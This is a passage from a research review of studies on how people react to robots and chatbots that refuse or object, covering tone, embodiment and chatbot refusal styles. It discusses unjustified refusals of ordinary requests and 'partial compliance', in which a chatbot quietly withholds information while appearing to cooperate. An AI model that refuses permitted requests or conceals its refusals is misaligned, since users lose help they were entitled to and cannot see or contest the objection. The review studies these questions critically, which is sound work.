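A body changes how people feel about a machine more readily than how they act. In *How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement*, Biswas and Murray had 71 people play rock-paper-scissors against both a Pepper humanoid and an Alexa voice assistant. People rated Pepper higher on trust (4.18 against 3.87) and engagement (4.30 against 3.65), but neither machine objected to anything, and the two products differ in much besides the body. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025),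 a robot or a chatbot, each running on a language model, asked people to volunteer, and they said how many hours they would give. People rated the robot as slightly more empathetic but did not promise it more time, offering 3.7 hours to the robot and 3.8 to the chatbot, averaged over a warm and a neutral tone. This study tested an appeal rather than an objection, and it measured the hours people promised, not the hours they worked.

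### Moral advice from a robot or a web page

A body might matter more for moral objections than for other kinds, if people are reluctant to take moral correction from software. *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot* (2023) compared two versions of Delphi, a language model trained to answer moral questions. Participants questioned it through either a humanlike robot or a web page to judge whether it was morally competent and could be trusted. They rated both versions highly on both counts, but found both lacking because Delphi could not justify its judgements, and had little intention of relying on it in future. The robot's body did not make up for the missing reasons. But the study measured opinions of an adviser that people could question freely, and no one had to choose between Delphi's judgement and their own.

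*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) did record such choices. Military cadets gave a judgement on a five-point scale, received advice from a robot or a human to minimise the total number of deaths, and answered again. Most had first leaned the other way, so the advice amounted to a disagreement for many of them. The median moved from 2 to 3, towards the advice, with both kinds of adviser. The size of the shift did not differ detectably between them (p = 0.78), even though swapping a robot for a person is a bigger change than swapping it for a web page.

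That seems to conflict with the radar experiment, in which a human coach kept people going more than twice as long as a robot did. The cadets' adviser gave them something to weigh, how many people would die, while the coach mostly repeated a demand, which may explain the difference.

### Arguing with an AI by voice and by text

The cleanest test would randomly assign people to hear an AI's objection or read the same objection, then record what they decide. The large recent experiments come close but don't do this. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The study looked separately at the model's arguments and at its social sycophancy, meaning the ways it flattered and accommodated the speaker. Sycophancy was nearly universal and was associated with how people experienced the conversation, but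 not with how far their opinions moved. Nobody had the conversation in writing, so the study cannot compare speech with text.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that an AI arguing against people's views shifted their beliefs more than a control conversation did, both among 32 people who typed and among 24 who spoke. The speakers also saw a transcript as they went, so they were reading as well as listening. These comparisons with a control do not show that speech and text are equally persuasive.

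*Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) analyses debates in which business students took a position on a case and an AI automatically argued the opposite. Students chose between voice and text and often switched from one case to the next, so the researchers could compare the same student's debates in each. Voice debates were structured differently and had a wider spread of ideas. The analysis does not cover whether anyone changed their mind, and because students chose the channel, those who felt like talking that day may already have been in a more expansive mood.

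Within text, the format of a disagreement seems to matter less than its content. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Rand and colleagues (2026) found that an AI still reduced belief in conspiracy theories when its replies were half as long, when the exchange was presented as a debate, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. The effect fell substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts and arguments. It may also hold when speech replaces text, but none of these variations used a voice.

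### Social pressure and information

Psychologists distinguish normative influence, where people go along with others to be accepted, from informational influence, where they do so to be right. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) cites earlier research that separated the two. Normative influence was stronger when it came from humans, while informational influence was about the same from computers, robots and humans. This difference would explain much of the evidence on channels. A body or a voice can make an objection more awkward to dismiss, which affects how people feel about the machine and perhaps how long they tolerate its repeated objections, but it adds little when people are using the objection to work out what is true. The behavioural experiments fit this explanation, though most were so small that they rule out only very large effects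 of channel on decisions.

Informational influence can still mislead people. González-Oliveras and colleagues had 22 secondary school students solve a geometry problem with a Furhat, a robot with an animated face. After each student had produced evidence for the correct solution, the robot disagreed and defended a wrong one. Three students gave way at once and another 11 after a debate, so 14 of the 22 accepted the error. The robot argued in a neutral tone, without pleading or deliberate social cues, and González-Oliveras and colleagues suspect that this neutrality made its mistaken arguments seem more objective. The robot never raised a correct objection, and the study had no written version for comparison, so it is unknown whether students would have spotted the error more easily in writing.

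## Should a machine object politely or bluntly?

A machine that refuses an order can apologise for refusing or tell the person off. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams argued that a refusal should threaten the person's face in proportion to the seriousness of the wrong in the order. A robot that scolds people over trifles will lose their trust and goodwill, as a tactless colleague would. If it refuses a seriously wrong order too gently, it may seem to approve of the wrong. Jackson and colleagues consider only the person's face because they assume that a robot has none.

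### Matching the rebuke to the wrong

To test this view, Jackson and colleagues made videos of a Pepper robot teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there was money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper replied with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). The analysis covered 58 people recruited online, who watched all four combinations of request and reply and rated the robot after each. On the scales for harshness and politeness, 50 out of 100 meant the right amount.

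People found the rebuke far too harsh a reply to the request for a hint. Jackson and colleagues report their evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The factor for this finding was almost 89,000. The evidence that the mild question about the wallet was not harsh enough was much weaker, with a factor of 2.7, and researchers usually treat anything between a third and three as inconclusive. People judged the two matched replies to be close to the right level of harshness.

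Rebuking the student over a hint also made the robot clearly less likeable than before, which no other reply did. Since being too gentle about the wallet had no such effect, Jackson and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of lower face threat. That is sensible if the aim is a robot that people like. But they argued against gentleness because it might make a serious wrong look acceptable, and likeability doesn't measure that.

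They also asked how serious each request was and whether the robot would have been right to comply. The robot's reply made no meaningful difference to the answers. Looking in the wallet seemed about as acceptable after the mild question as after the rebuke. This weakens the moral case for proportionality, at least for bystanders who can see what someone is asking.

The politeness ratings don't fit the theory neatly either. People thought Pepper slightly too polite before it had refused anything, at 60 out of 100, and the mild question about the wallet raised the rating to 67. The rebuke over the hint lowered it to roughly the right level. People therefore rated the same sentence as much too harsh but about polite enough. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to Pepper's excessive politeness at the start. People may also answer such scales loosely.

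Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, thought that Pepper's narrow waist and skirt-like base had affected how people judged its politeness. They repeated the experiment with a Nao, which they called Bob for some participants and Alice for others, with a matching voice and blue or pink subtitles. The student who made the request was either a man or a woman. The 118 people in the analysis now clearly judged the rebuke too harsh for the hint and the question not harsh enough for the wallet (p < 0.001 for each). This is the best evidence that people want a refusal to fit the offence.

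The results on gender are harder to interpret. People thought the robot too polite when it refused a man. Men seemed to like the male robot more after a rebuke and the female robot less, although no single comparison behind this pattern was significant. Participants also tended to find a robot of their own gender less harsh. Likeability depended on the combination of all five factors in the experiment, and the three gender factors split the sample into eight groups of about 15 people, so repeating the experiment could easily give a different pattern. Jackson and colleagues present their conclusions only as possibilities.

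If something like this pattern holds, designers can't determine in advance how much a sentence threatens someone's face, because that depends on who seems to be speaking and to whom. A robot could correct for this by being gentler with women than with men, but it would be acting on a stereotype.

### Formal but never indirect

Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, doubted that robots can use the same range of manners as people, an assumption behind proportionality. People expect to have more power over a robot than over a human in the same role, so they may not think it has the standing to tell them off. And a robot that calls someone "friend" implies a bond it can't have. The researchers tested plain proportionality and failed to confirm it, then proposed bounded proportionality, in which the robot still adjusts its harshness to the offence but uses only direct,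 formal language. It is blunt about wrongs with material consequences and formally polite about social ones.

Their participants were 31 people from an engineering university, who each played Riley, a member of a team building a circuit with a Furhat robot. When a teammate called Sam left the room, a laptop prompted them to make an improper request of the robot: to hand over the code Sam needed to collect payment, to shave five minutes off the team's recorded time, to agree that Sam was unqualified, or to pretend, as a joke, not to recognise Sam. The robot had one reply for each of the four politeness strategies, and everyone went through all 16 pairings of request and reply. Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 200 people in *We Don’t Ask Such Things* (2026). These participants watched ten-second videos of someone else playing Riley, and each rated four pairings.

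The table gives average ratings out of seven. "Effective" means that the participant thought the reply likely to deal with the improper request.

| Robot's reply | Effective, 2024 | Effective, 2026 | Appropriate, 2024 | Appropriate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt: "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.11 | 5.76 |
| Formal: an apology, then "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.00 | 5.13 | 5.85 | 6.14 |
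| Familiar: "Well, aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 4.12 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 5.24 |
| Vague: "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.62 | 5.14 |

Both groups preferred the direct replies. In the replication, the formal reply scored one point higher than the vague reply on appropriateness (roughly 0.7 standard deviations), and the blunt reply scored higher than the vague reply on effectiveness by a similar margin. The formal and blunt replies differed less from each other. The formal reply scored 0.4 points higher on appropriateness (about 0.3 standard deviations), and the two were level on effectiveness.

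These results support directness more than they support proportion, the idea that harshness should match the offence. If proportion matters, the best reply should change with the request, and in the 2024 study it did to some extent. The students rated the blunt and formal replies about equally appropriate when Riley asked for Sam's code (5.8 and 5.9), but rated the formal one much more appropriate when Riley insulted Sam (5.7 against 4.5). The replication, however, found evidence against any such shift in effectiveness and was inconclusive on appropriateness. Both studies also measured directly whether each reply was too polite or too harsh for the request, and found evidence that no pairing of reply and request stood out.

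Mott and colleagues suggest that the requests were too alike, since a slap or hate speech might call for a harsher reply than any question does. They may be right, but going by the larger study, a robot that always replied formally would do about as well as one that switched between the two replies, without having to judge how serious each request was. One result favours bluntness, because people thought the formal reply was more polite than the requests deserved and the blunt one was closer to the right level. Apparently, they still considered the formal reply the most appropriate.

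The replies also differed in more than politeness. The experiments tested only one reply for each of the four strategies, and another reply using the same strategy might have fared differently. The familiar reply is closer to sarcasm than to warmth. Riley can't tell from it or from the vague reply whether the robot will comply, whereas the blunt reply opens with "No". One participant in the replication complained that nobody could tell whether the robot meant yes or no. A friendly reply that plainly refused might avoid that complaint, which is about clarity. Pepper's mild question was also indirect, yet people found it a suitable answer to the request for a hint.

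There is little other evidence about why people disliked indirect speech. Mott and colleagues write that participants found it uncanny or irritating, but only five of the 200 discussed the robot's wording. Participants had been asked what else they would want to know before judging such a robot at work, not what they thought of its wording.

Most had other concerns. About 75 wrote about how the robot worked, and about 65 wrote about the circumstances, such as whether Riley had a history of improper requests. About 20 worried about what the robot recorded and who would see it. Another 17 raised its power to enforce its designers' norms, and one person wondered whether it would hold its position if someone pressed it. Anyone deciding whether to override a refusal would also want to know some of these things, and none of the four replies includes that information.

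Mott and colleagues also argue that formal language may be more honest. Banter and endearments imply feelings that a robot lacks, while stiff, rule-bound speech reminds people that they are dealing with a machine. This is plausible, but neither experiment measured what people came to believe about the robot's feelings.

### Tone as a sign of seriousness

A machine could help people judge its objections by being blunt only about serious matters, though none of these experiments tested this. People could then learn to treat bluntness as a sign of a serious problem and save their attention for the objections that most need it.

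The experiments couldn't have shown that people judge how serious a request is by the robot's tone, because they deliberately paired tones and requests in every combination. Someone who has just watched a robot rebuke a student over a hint and then gently question a search of a wallet has no reason to rely on its tone. Mott and colleagues found in 2024 that the robot's reply did not affect how wrong people thought the request was. The data were about 12 times more probable if the reply had no effect than if it had one, and about 17 times in the replication. A fair test would need a machine that used its tones consistently, and people who couldn't already see how serious the matter was.

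Even a machine that consistently matched its tone to the seriousness of an order could only go by its own estimate of that seriousness. If it mistook a harmless order for a seriously harmful one, it would raise a false alarm in its most insistent tone.

The robot also never mistakenly refused a plainly innocent order in these experiments. The prank and the hint came closest, but people still saw some wrong in both. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether a blunt refusal makes people more likely to give in when the machine is mistaken. Most of the raters, including those in both of Jackson's experiments and the replication, only watched a robot refuse someone else. The 31 students in 2024 did speak to the robot, but they followed a script, so it never denied them anything they wanted. People might well approve of a robot rebuking a would-be thief but resent the same words when directed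 at them.

### When a robot wants someone to move

Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, had people imagine a situation in which they had something to lose. A robot has to clean where somebody is busy, and asks that person to move. The robot isn't refusing an order, but it opposes what the person is doing, and the person can carry on regardless, so the situation is close to a protest.

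In the first online study, 61 people, mostly students, imagined putting luggage into station lockers. In the second, 93 imagined preparing food in their kitchen 15 minutes before a party. Both groups saw short clips of several robots, read what the robot did or said next, and chose whether to move, finish their own task first or stay put. The robot might ask "Would you please clear the way for me?", order them to step aside, or threaten to call security (in the station) or go on strike (in the kitchen). Only about 20 people in the first study and 32 in the second judged each approach.

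Babel and colleagues found that harsh approaches were unpopular and, contrary to their expectations, less effective. At the station, about 86% of people said they would move for a robot that apologised or thanked them, compared with 41% for one that grew louder until bystanders noticed. An order to step aside worked no better than waiting in silence. In the kitchen, 46% would leave for a typical polite request, but only 26% when the robot said "Thank you for leaving the kitchen", which took their agreement for granted. Threats and demands repeated three times caused the most fear. People also found a threat more acceptable from a human cleaner than from any robot, which fits the idea that they don't think robots have the standing to threaten them.

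Nine people in the kitchen study wrote that they would switch the robot off if it took a harsh approach. This is worse than an ordinary override, because the robot then can't object to the next mistake either.

In the first study, how acceptable people found the robot's behaviour at the station was not correlated with whether they said they would move. In the kitchen, the two were moderately correlated (0.39 to 0.46). Participants' approval of formal or proportionate refusals is therefore an uncertain guide to whether they would heed them. In these studies, too, people only said what they would do.

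People's actual behaviour in a similar conflict was less clear-cut. In a virtual-reality kitchen, 57 people sorted dishes against the clock until a robot came in to clean and asked them to step aside. If they stayed, it asked again in a different way, and the order of polite requests, commands and appeals to the benefit of a clean kitchen varied between groups. On the first occasion, more than 60% of people moved in three of the six groups, all of which heard a command at some point in the sequence. In the other three, about half moved. None of these differences was significant, as might be expected with only seven to nine people per group. People did rate a robot that opened politely as more acceptable and trustworthy than one that opened with a command, but only the first time they met it.

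Politeness can keep working when it is repeated, however. In *It Will Not Take Long!*, Babel, Hock and colleagues (2022) had 103 people complete six trials with a household robot over two online sessions. The robot appealed to people, commanded them or played down its request, and it thanked some of them when they gave way. Playing down the request and then thanking people worked best. It was the only combination with which people said they would comply with the robot about as often as with a member of their household. Trust in the robot also rose over time. Perhaps courtesy builds goodwill, but when a robot says its task will be quick and it is, people also have good reason to believe the robot next time.

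### Courtesy and the expectation of authority

The largest of these studies varied both the robot's wording and the status people expected it to have. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) showed 335 people first-person videos of a delivery robot arriving at a lift. Participants imagined that they were short of time and carrying heavy shopping, and that the lift had room for either them or the robot, but not both. Beforehand, some had read a note saying that the robot's makers had programmed it to be submissive and give priority to humans. Others had read that it was programmed to be dominant and would not always give way.

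The robot said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and in both cases explained that it had to deliver food before it got cold. People chose whether to let it go first, knowing that doing so meant a 30-second wait. They saw what the robot did only after choosing, although they had already watched it behave the same way in an earlier round without a request.

| Expected manner | What the robot did | Gave way to polite request | Gave way to command |
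|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Went first | 83% | 65% |
| Submissive | Waited | 68% | 50% |
| Submissive | Went first | 62% | 56% |

Babel and colleagues' results suggest that the polite request was more effective than the command, as well as more acceptable. They conclude that it was no more effective because none of the three comparisons was significant on its own (p = 0.06, 0.08 and 0.63). But all three favor the polite request, and pooling them gives about 71% for the request against 57% for the command, a gap that would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. Nobody planned this pooled comparison in advance, but its result agrees with the earlier online studies.

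The command also produced more reactance, the anger and urge to argue back that people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. Reactance was highest when people expected a submissive robot and got one that gave orders and then went first. People who had meant to take the lift but saw the robot take it reported much more reactance than those who had let the robot go first, about 5.5 against 2.4 to 3.1. Their reactance was just as high when the robot had asked politely.

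People who expected the robot to be dominant seem to have given way to its polite request more often (83% versus 68%), though the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). They may have deferred to the robot's status, as they would to an official's. Some may instead have seen no point in resisting, since people who had read that the robot was dominant put the chance of its going first at 75% on average. The note about dominance gave them no information about whether the robot had the better claim to the lift, because its reason for going first, cold food, was the same in every condition.

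People said they would give way more often to a human courier than to the robot when both behaved the same way (72% against 50% in one of the groups that heard a command). The comparison is rough because they saw the robot on video but only imagined the courier. Babel and colleagues suggest that the public may need to stop seeing service robots as inferior if the robots are to do their jobs. They add that people should perhaps always be free to refuse a robot without fearing consequences such as shame. These suggestions are in tension, since a robot with more status is harder to refuse.

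### Good manners and trust

Politeness can also increase people's trust in a machine, which could do harm if the machine has poor judgement. In both 2021 studies, people trusted a robot less when it threatened or gave orders than when it asked nicely, and they trusted the polite robot at the lift more than the commanding one. But the researchers never varied how competent the robots were, and politeness is not evidence that a machine has judged a situation correctly. A machine can mislead people without being forceful, as when students accepted wrong geometry from a neutral-sounding Furhat.

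If polite wording makes people heed both sound and unsound objections more often, it has the same drawback as the more forceful wording in the earlier invented example. Suppose it raises both rates by 14 percentage points, the pooled gap at the lift. With the losses from that example, politeness lowers the expected loss per objection by 0.17 if one objection in five is sound. If only one in twenty is sound, politeness raises the expected loss by 0.06, so blunt wording would do less harm.

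Politeness may not help sound and unsound objections equally. Reactance could make people reject a blunt objection without considering it. If people would consider the same objection when it was put politely, politeness would help sound objections more than unsound ones. But politeness might just as easily lead people to agree without checking. The lift experiment can't show which of these happens, because the robot gave the same reason every time and nobody could say whether it deserved to go first.

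## How do people react to different kinds of chatbot refusal?

A chatbot can refuse in one line, give a reason, offer something else, or answer so vaguely that nobody notices the refusal. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) is an early controlled comparison of such styles. One of its two studies dealt with requests beyond a chatbot's technical ability, and the other with requests that a policy ruled out. The baseline style was a brief denial with no reason, and the alternatives were a factual style, an opinionated style, and a diverting style that steered the person elsewhere.

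Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. These findings are ratings and don't show what people did next.

### Five replies to the same question

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, also varied the reason for asking. Their 480 participants, recruited online in the United States, each judged eight exchanges, which gave 3,840 judgements. Participants read a harmless-looking question, such as how to light a fire without matches, along with a motive to imagine. They might be a camper learning survival skills, or someone planning a crime who might need to burn the evidence. GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance:

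- Direct refusal: "I can't answer that."
- Explanation: a refusal with a reason, for example that the information could enable harm.
- Redirection: a refusal that offers help with a related, safer topic.
- Partial compliance: general information that leaves out the specifics and doesn't mention refusing.
- Full compliance: a complete answer.

For half the participants, the chatbot answered questions asked with a harmless motive and refused those asked with a malicious one. For the other half, it did the reverse. Each participant saw each kind of refusal once. The averages below, out of seven, follow from the published regression coefficients.

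| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Explanation | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Zheng and colleagues report that partial compliance cuts negative reactions by more than half compared with direct refusal. This is true of the increase in frustration relative to a full answer. Direct refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points and partial compliance raised it by 1.11, which is 61% less. But the overall level of frustration was about a third lower.

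The kind of reply explained 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the motive for asking explained less than 0.1%. Even people with a malicious motive preferred a full answer to any refusal. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because the questions included how vaccines work and why a balanced diet is good for you, and answering them gives a propagandist very little help. Participants also only imagined the malicious motive, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how well they kept it in mind. People might react quite differently when the request itself is dangerous.

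### Justified and unjustified refusals

The motive's average effect was close to zero partly because it worked in opposite directions. It made people think better of most refusals and slightly worse of full answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite about refusals, that people reacted more negatively to them when the motive was malicious, but their analysis can't support this. It contains a separate term for whether the reply suited the motive, which the reply and the motive together already determine. The analysis therefore has no unique way of dividing the effect among the three. Adding the coefficients back together avoids the problem and gives these averages:

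| Reply | Appropriate, harmless motive | Appropriate, malicious motive | Satisfied, harmless motive | Satisfied, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Explanation | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Direct refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

People judged a direct refusal about one point more appropriate when the motive was malicious than when it was not. The difference was smaller for an explanation (0.6) and for redirection (0.3). Partial compliance was the best-liked way of withholding information, but people's reactions to it depended least on whether the chatbot should have withheld it, and they found it slightly less appropriate when the chatbot had good reason to do so.

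This unplanned comparison is between one half of the participants and the other, and each average for a refusal is based on about 240 ratings. But the pattern is what one would expect if people who got a vague answer didn't know the chatbot had refused.

### Votes on ethical and technical refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests using a classifier that was right about 88% of the time on test cases. The classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite law, safety or propriety, from technical ones, which cite a lack of information or ability. It also identified disclaimers, in which the chatbot mentions such a concern but attempts the task anyway.

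| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch suggests that people resent ethical refusals because they feel judged, whereas a technical refusal only tells them about a limit. That is plausible, but the two kinds of refusal also respond to different requests. Someone who asks a chatbot without internet access for today's gold price may half expect to get no answer. Pasch's regression controls for the competing models and for features of their replies, but not for what people asked, so it can't show that the stated reason for refusing caused the difference in reactions.

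These votes are at least choices by people who had asked their own questions, but the voters usually had a rival answer on the same screen. A win rate of 4% shows that they preferred an answer to a refusal when both were available. It is little help in predicting whether they would accept a refusal if they had no alternative.

The votes depended a little on whether a refusal was warranted. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of their contests and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts, which included requests for light-hearted jokes and for help with cheating in video games, won 7% and lost 55%. The tool is a crude guide to whether a refusal is warranted, but the difference is in the same direction as in the ratings of direct refusals in Zheng's experiment.

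Longer ethical refusals also did better, by nine percentage points for each standard deviation of length. Pasch takes this as a reason to include context or alternatives. But length added about eight points across replies of all kinds, so voters may simply like longer replies.

### Preferring a wrong answer to none

People prefer even false answers to refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, with a mix of correct answers and plausible false ones. Most participants also saw two or four refusals. The chatbot said only that it was unable to answer, so these refusals were abstentions rather than objections.

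People could partly tell the false answers from the true ones, rating the false ones 0.8 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale. They still found the false answers more satisfying than a refusal. A refusal without a reason scored only 1.2 for satisfaction. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9 among people who received two refusals. Among those who received four, the score rose only to 1.4, an increase that chance could explain. People who received four explained refusals read each of two stock reasons twice, so the repetition may have annoyed them more than the number of refusals did.

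People also didn't take a refusal as a sign that the chatbot was careful. They judged its other answers no more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused. If satisfaction were the only test of a good reply, a chatbot that didn't know an answer would do better to make one up than to refuse.

### Should a chatbot admit that it is withholding something?

Partial compliance is disputed because it may hide the chatbot's objection. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous or incomplete, and they write that it creates "an illusion of compliance". If the illusion works, the person doesn't know that the chatbot has objected, so they can't choose to heed or override the objection.

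One question in the experiment was how to recover deleted messages from a phone. Someone trying to recover a relative's messages might take a vague reply to mean that the messages are permanently lost. After an open refusal, they could explain why they were asking or take the phone to a repair shop.

Participants noticed that partial compliance left something out. They rated it 1.3 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.2 points less for a direct refusal. But they also rated it about as transparent as a refusal that gave its reason, even though the question was about openness in deciding what to disclose. Many apparently saw that the answer lacked detail without recognising that the chatbot had chosen to withhold it.

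There is still a reasonable case for partial compliance. A chatbot usually can't tell who is asking, and general information does little harm in the wrong hands and is of some use to everyone else. A vague reply avoids accusing anyone, and people often use similar evasions to spare each other's feelings. Someone with bad intentions can also learn from an open refusal where the limit is and what to reword. Zheng and colleagues add that partial compliance respects the user's autonomy, but this is harder to accept because people can't decide what to do about a restriction they don't know exists.

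The main argument for refusing openly is that the chatbot may be wrong. *Useless but Safe?*, a 2026 benchmark, measures whether chatbots become helpful once a user clarifies that their aim is harmless. It treats a refusal as a breakdown in conversation that the user and chatbot can repair together, as people do when they misunderstand each other. A user who doesn't realise the chatbot has refused has no reason to start the repair.

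Openness may also matter more as people get used to a system. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed a woman who used chatbots for emotional support. She thought soft refusals, which change the subject, could feel gentler to newcomers but were "camouflaged" for regular users. She preferred hard refusals because "they're easy to identify". Zheng's participants encountered each kind of refusal once, so their ratings reflect a newcomer's reaction.

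Those ratings can't settle the dispute, because redirection, the open alternative closest to partial compliance, differed from it in two ways. It acknowledged the refusal, and it offered a safer topic instead of general information on the one the person had raised. None of the five replies gave the general information and then added a sentence such as "I've left out the specific steps." Adding that sentence might lose the chatbot very little goodwill. In Chatbot Arena, ethical disclaimers did far better against ordinary replies than ethical refusals did (27% against 4%), though this shows only that people tolerate a stated concern when the chatbot attempts the task anyway.

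*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer a model so that it still refuses but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. Human reviewers in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) preferred models trained to give safe, useful replies over models trained mainly to refuse. Neither result shows whether users notice what a reply leaves out.

### What models did, and what their training rewarded

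Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. They used their own 45 questions and 440 others that look harmful on the surface, each with no motive, a harmless one or a malicious one. When given a motive, the models complied more if it was harmless and refused more if it was malicious. OpenAI's GPT-4 models used direct refusal the most, and Claude favoured redirection.

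Overall, the models used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal. But GPT-4o, which sorted the replies, may have missed some cases, because nothing in a deliberately vague answer distinguishes it from a merely poor one.

Training may be part of the reason. A reward model scores replies, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot to produce higher-scoring ones. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models, plus GPT-4o as a judge. They often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and several of the six ranked direct refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. But two of the six ranked full compliance first for the harmful-looking questions, whatever the motive.

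Zheng and colleagues see the low scores for partial compliance as a gap between training and what users want. The gap is real, but it isn't clear that training should close it, because a deliberately vague reply neither answers well nor clearly refuses, and the same users also wanted full answers for people with malicious aims.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

Tang and colleagues studied people with more at stake in the question than most of these participants. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal, so the researchers also asked all respondents to judge scenarios based on news stories and Reddit posts. They acknowledge that such sources over-represent bad experiences.

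Professionals rated the refusals slightly more helpful than users did (4.07 against 3.64 on a scale from one to seven). Both groups expected better effects in the long term than in the short term. So few people took part that these figures are only a rough guide. The interviews are more informative about why a refusal hurts.

Several users felt that the chatbot had misread them. One mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, though it hadn't when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Another asked about ritual uses of a prayer, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't break curses. Such unjustified refusals also changed how people saw the conversation. The man who had mentioned his drinking began to wonder what the company would do with what he had said.

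Others felt shame or loss. The woman who preferred hard refusals still said that her first ones felt like blame. She liked how the companion app Replika declines, by apologising that it is still learning to talk about the topic. Her preference matches the votes in Chatbot Arena, where people punished technical refusals less than ethical ones. But if the real reason is a policy, blaming a lack of skill is misleading, because it suggests that the person should wait for a better version when explaining themselves or going elsewhere might help more.

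Refusals in these conversations often end by recommending professional help. The man with the question about alcohol found this infantilising because he already knew he could see a doctor. The professionals mostly favoured these referrals as the safest option, although one said that merely giving out a crisis number could feel as though "the AI is hanging up on them". People's circumstances also affected whether they could use the advice. One man who came to think the chatbot had been right to send him for help lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

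### What people do after a refusal

That man's case is one of the few with a record of what happened after the refusal. He was angry when the chatbot refused, and accepted its advice only later. Another user decided that it was "just a machine trying to be safe", but still felt that nobody could help. A third moved from ChatGPT to Gemini, which couldn't go as deep as they wanted but gave them some guidance. Six interviews can't show how often people accept a refusal, give up or switch systems, or whether the form of the refusal affects their response.

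In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS, for signs that users were pleased or displeased with a reply. Signs of displeasure included rewording the request, pointing out an error and asking for clarification. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and they were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere.

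This seems to conflict with the heavy penalty for refusals in Chatbot Arena, which is where the LMSYS conversations come from. Users may be more willing to vote against a refusal than to complain about it, because a vote takes one click, while a complaint takes effort and may achieve nothing. Or the samples may have contained too few refusals to reveal a difference. Each had about 1,000 replies, so a WildChat sample would have included fewer than ten refusals.

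A study of whether refusals make people try again would have to track what users do after every refusal and compare it with what they do after ordinary replies. The comparison is needed because people often rephrase their requests anyway. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that about 31% of all user messages in WildChat were new attempts at an earlier request, whatever the reply had been.

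Liu and colleagues also noticed that users tend to praise a chatbot for not refusing an improper request, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Training a model on such praise would teach it to stop raising valid objections.

Researchers have looked more closely at what chatbots do when someone rejects their advice than at how people react to a refusal. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (2026) tested 17 chatbots with a scripted user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and turned down a recommendation to seek outside help up to ten times. The study ran 150 conversations with each chatbot and counted how many rejections it took before the chatbot stopped recommending help. Because the user was scripted, the study can't show whether a persistent chatbot gets people to seek help or drives them away. Logs of real conversations have a similar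 limitation, since someone who closes the window after a refusal leaves no next message to analyse.

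## Do reasons help people judge an objection, or only make them accept it?

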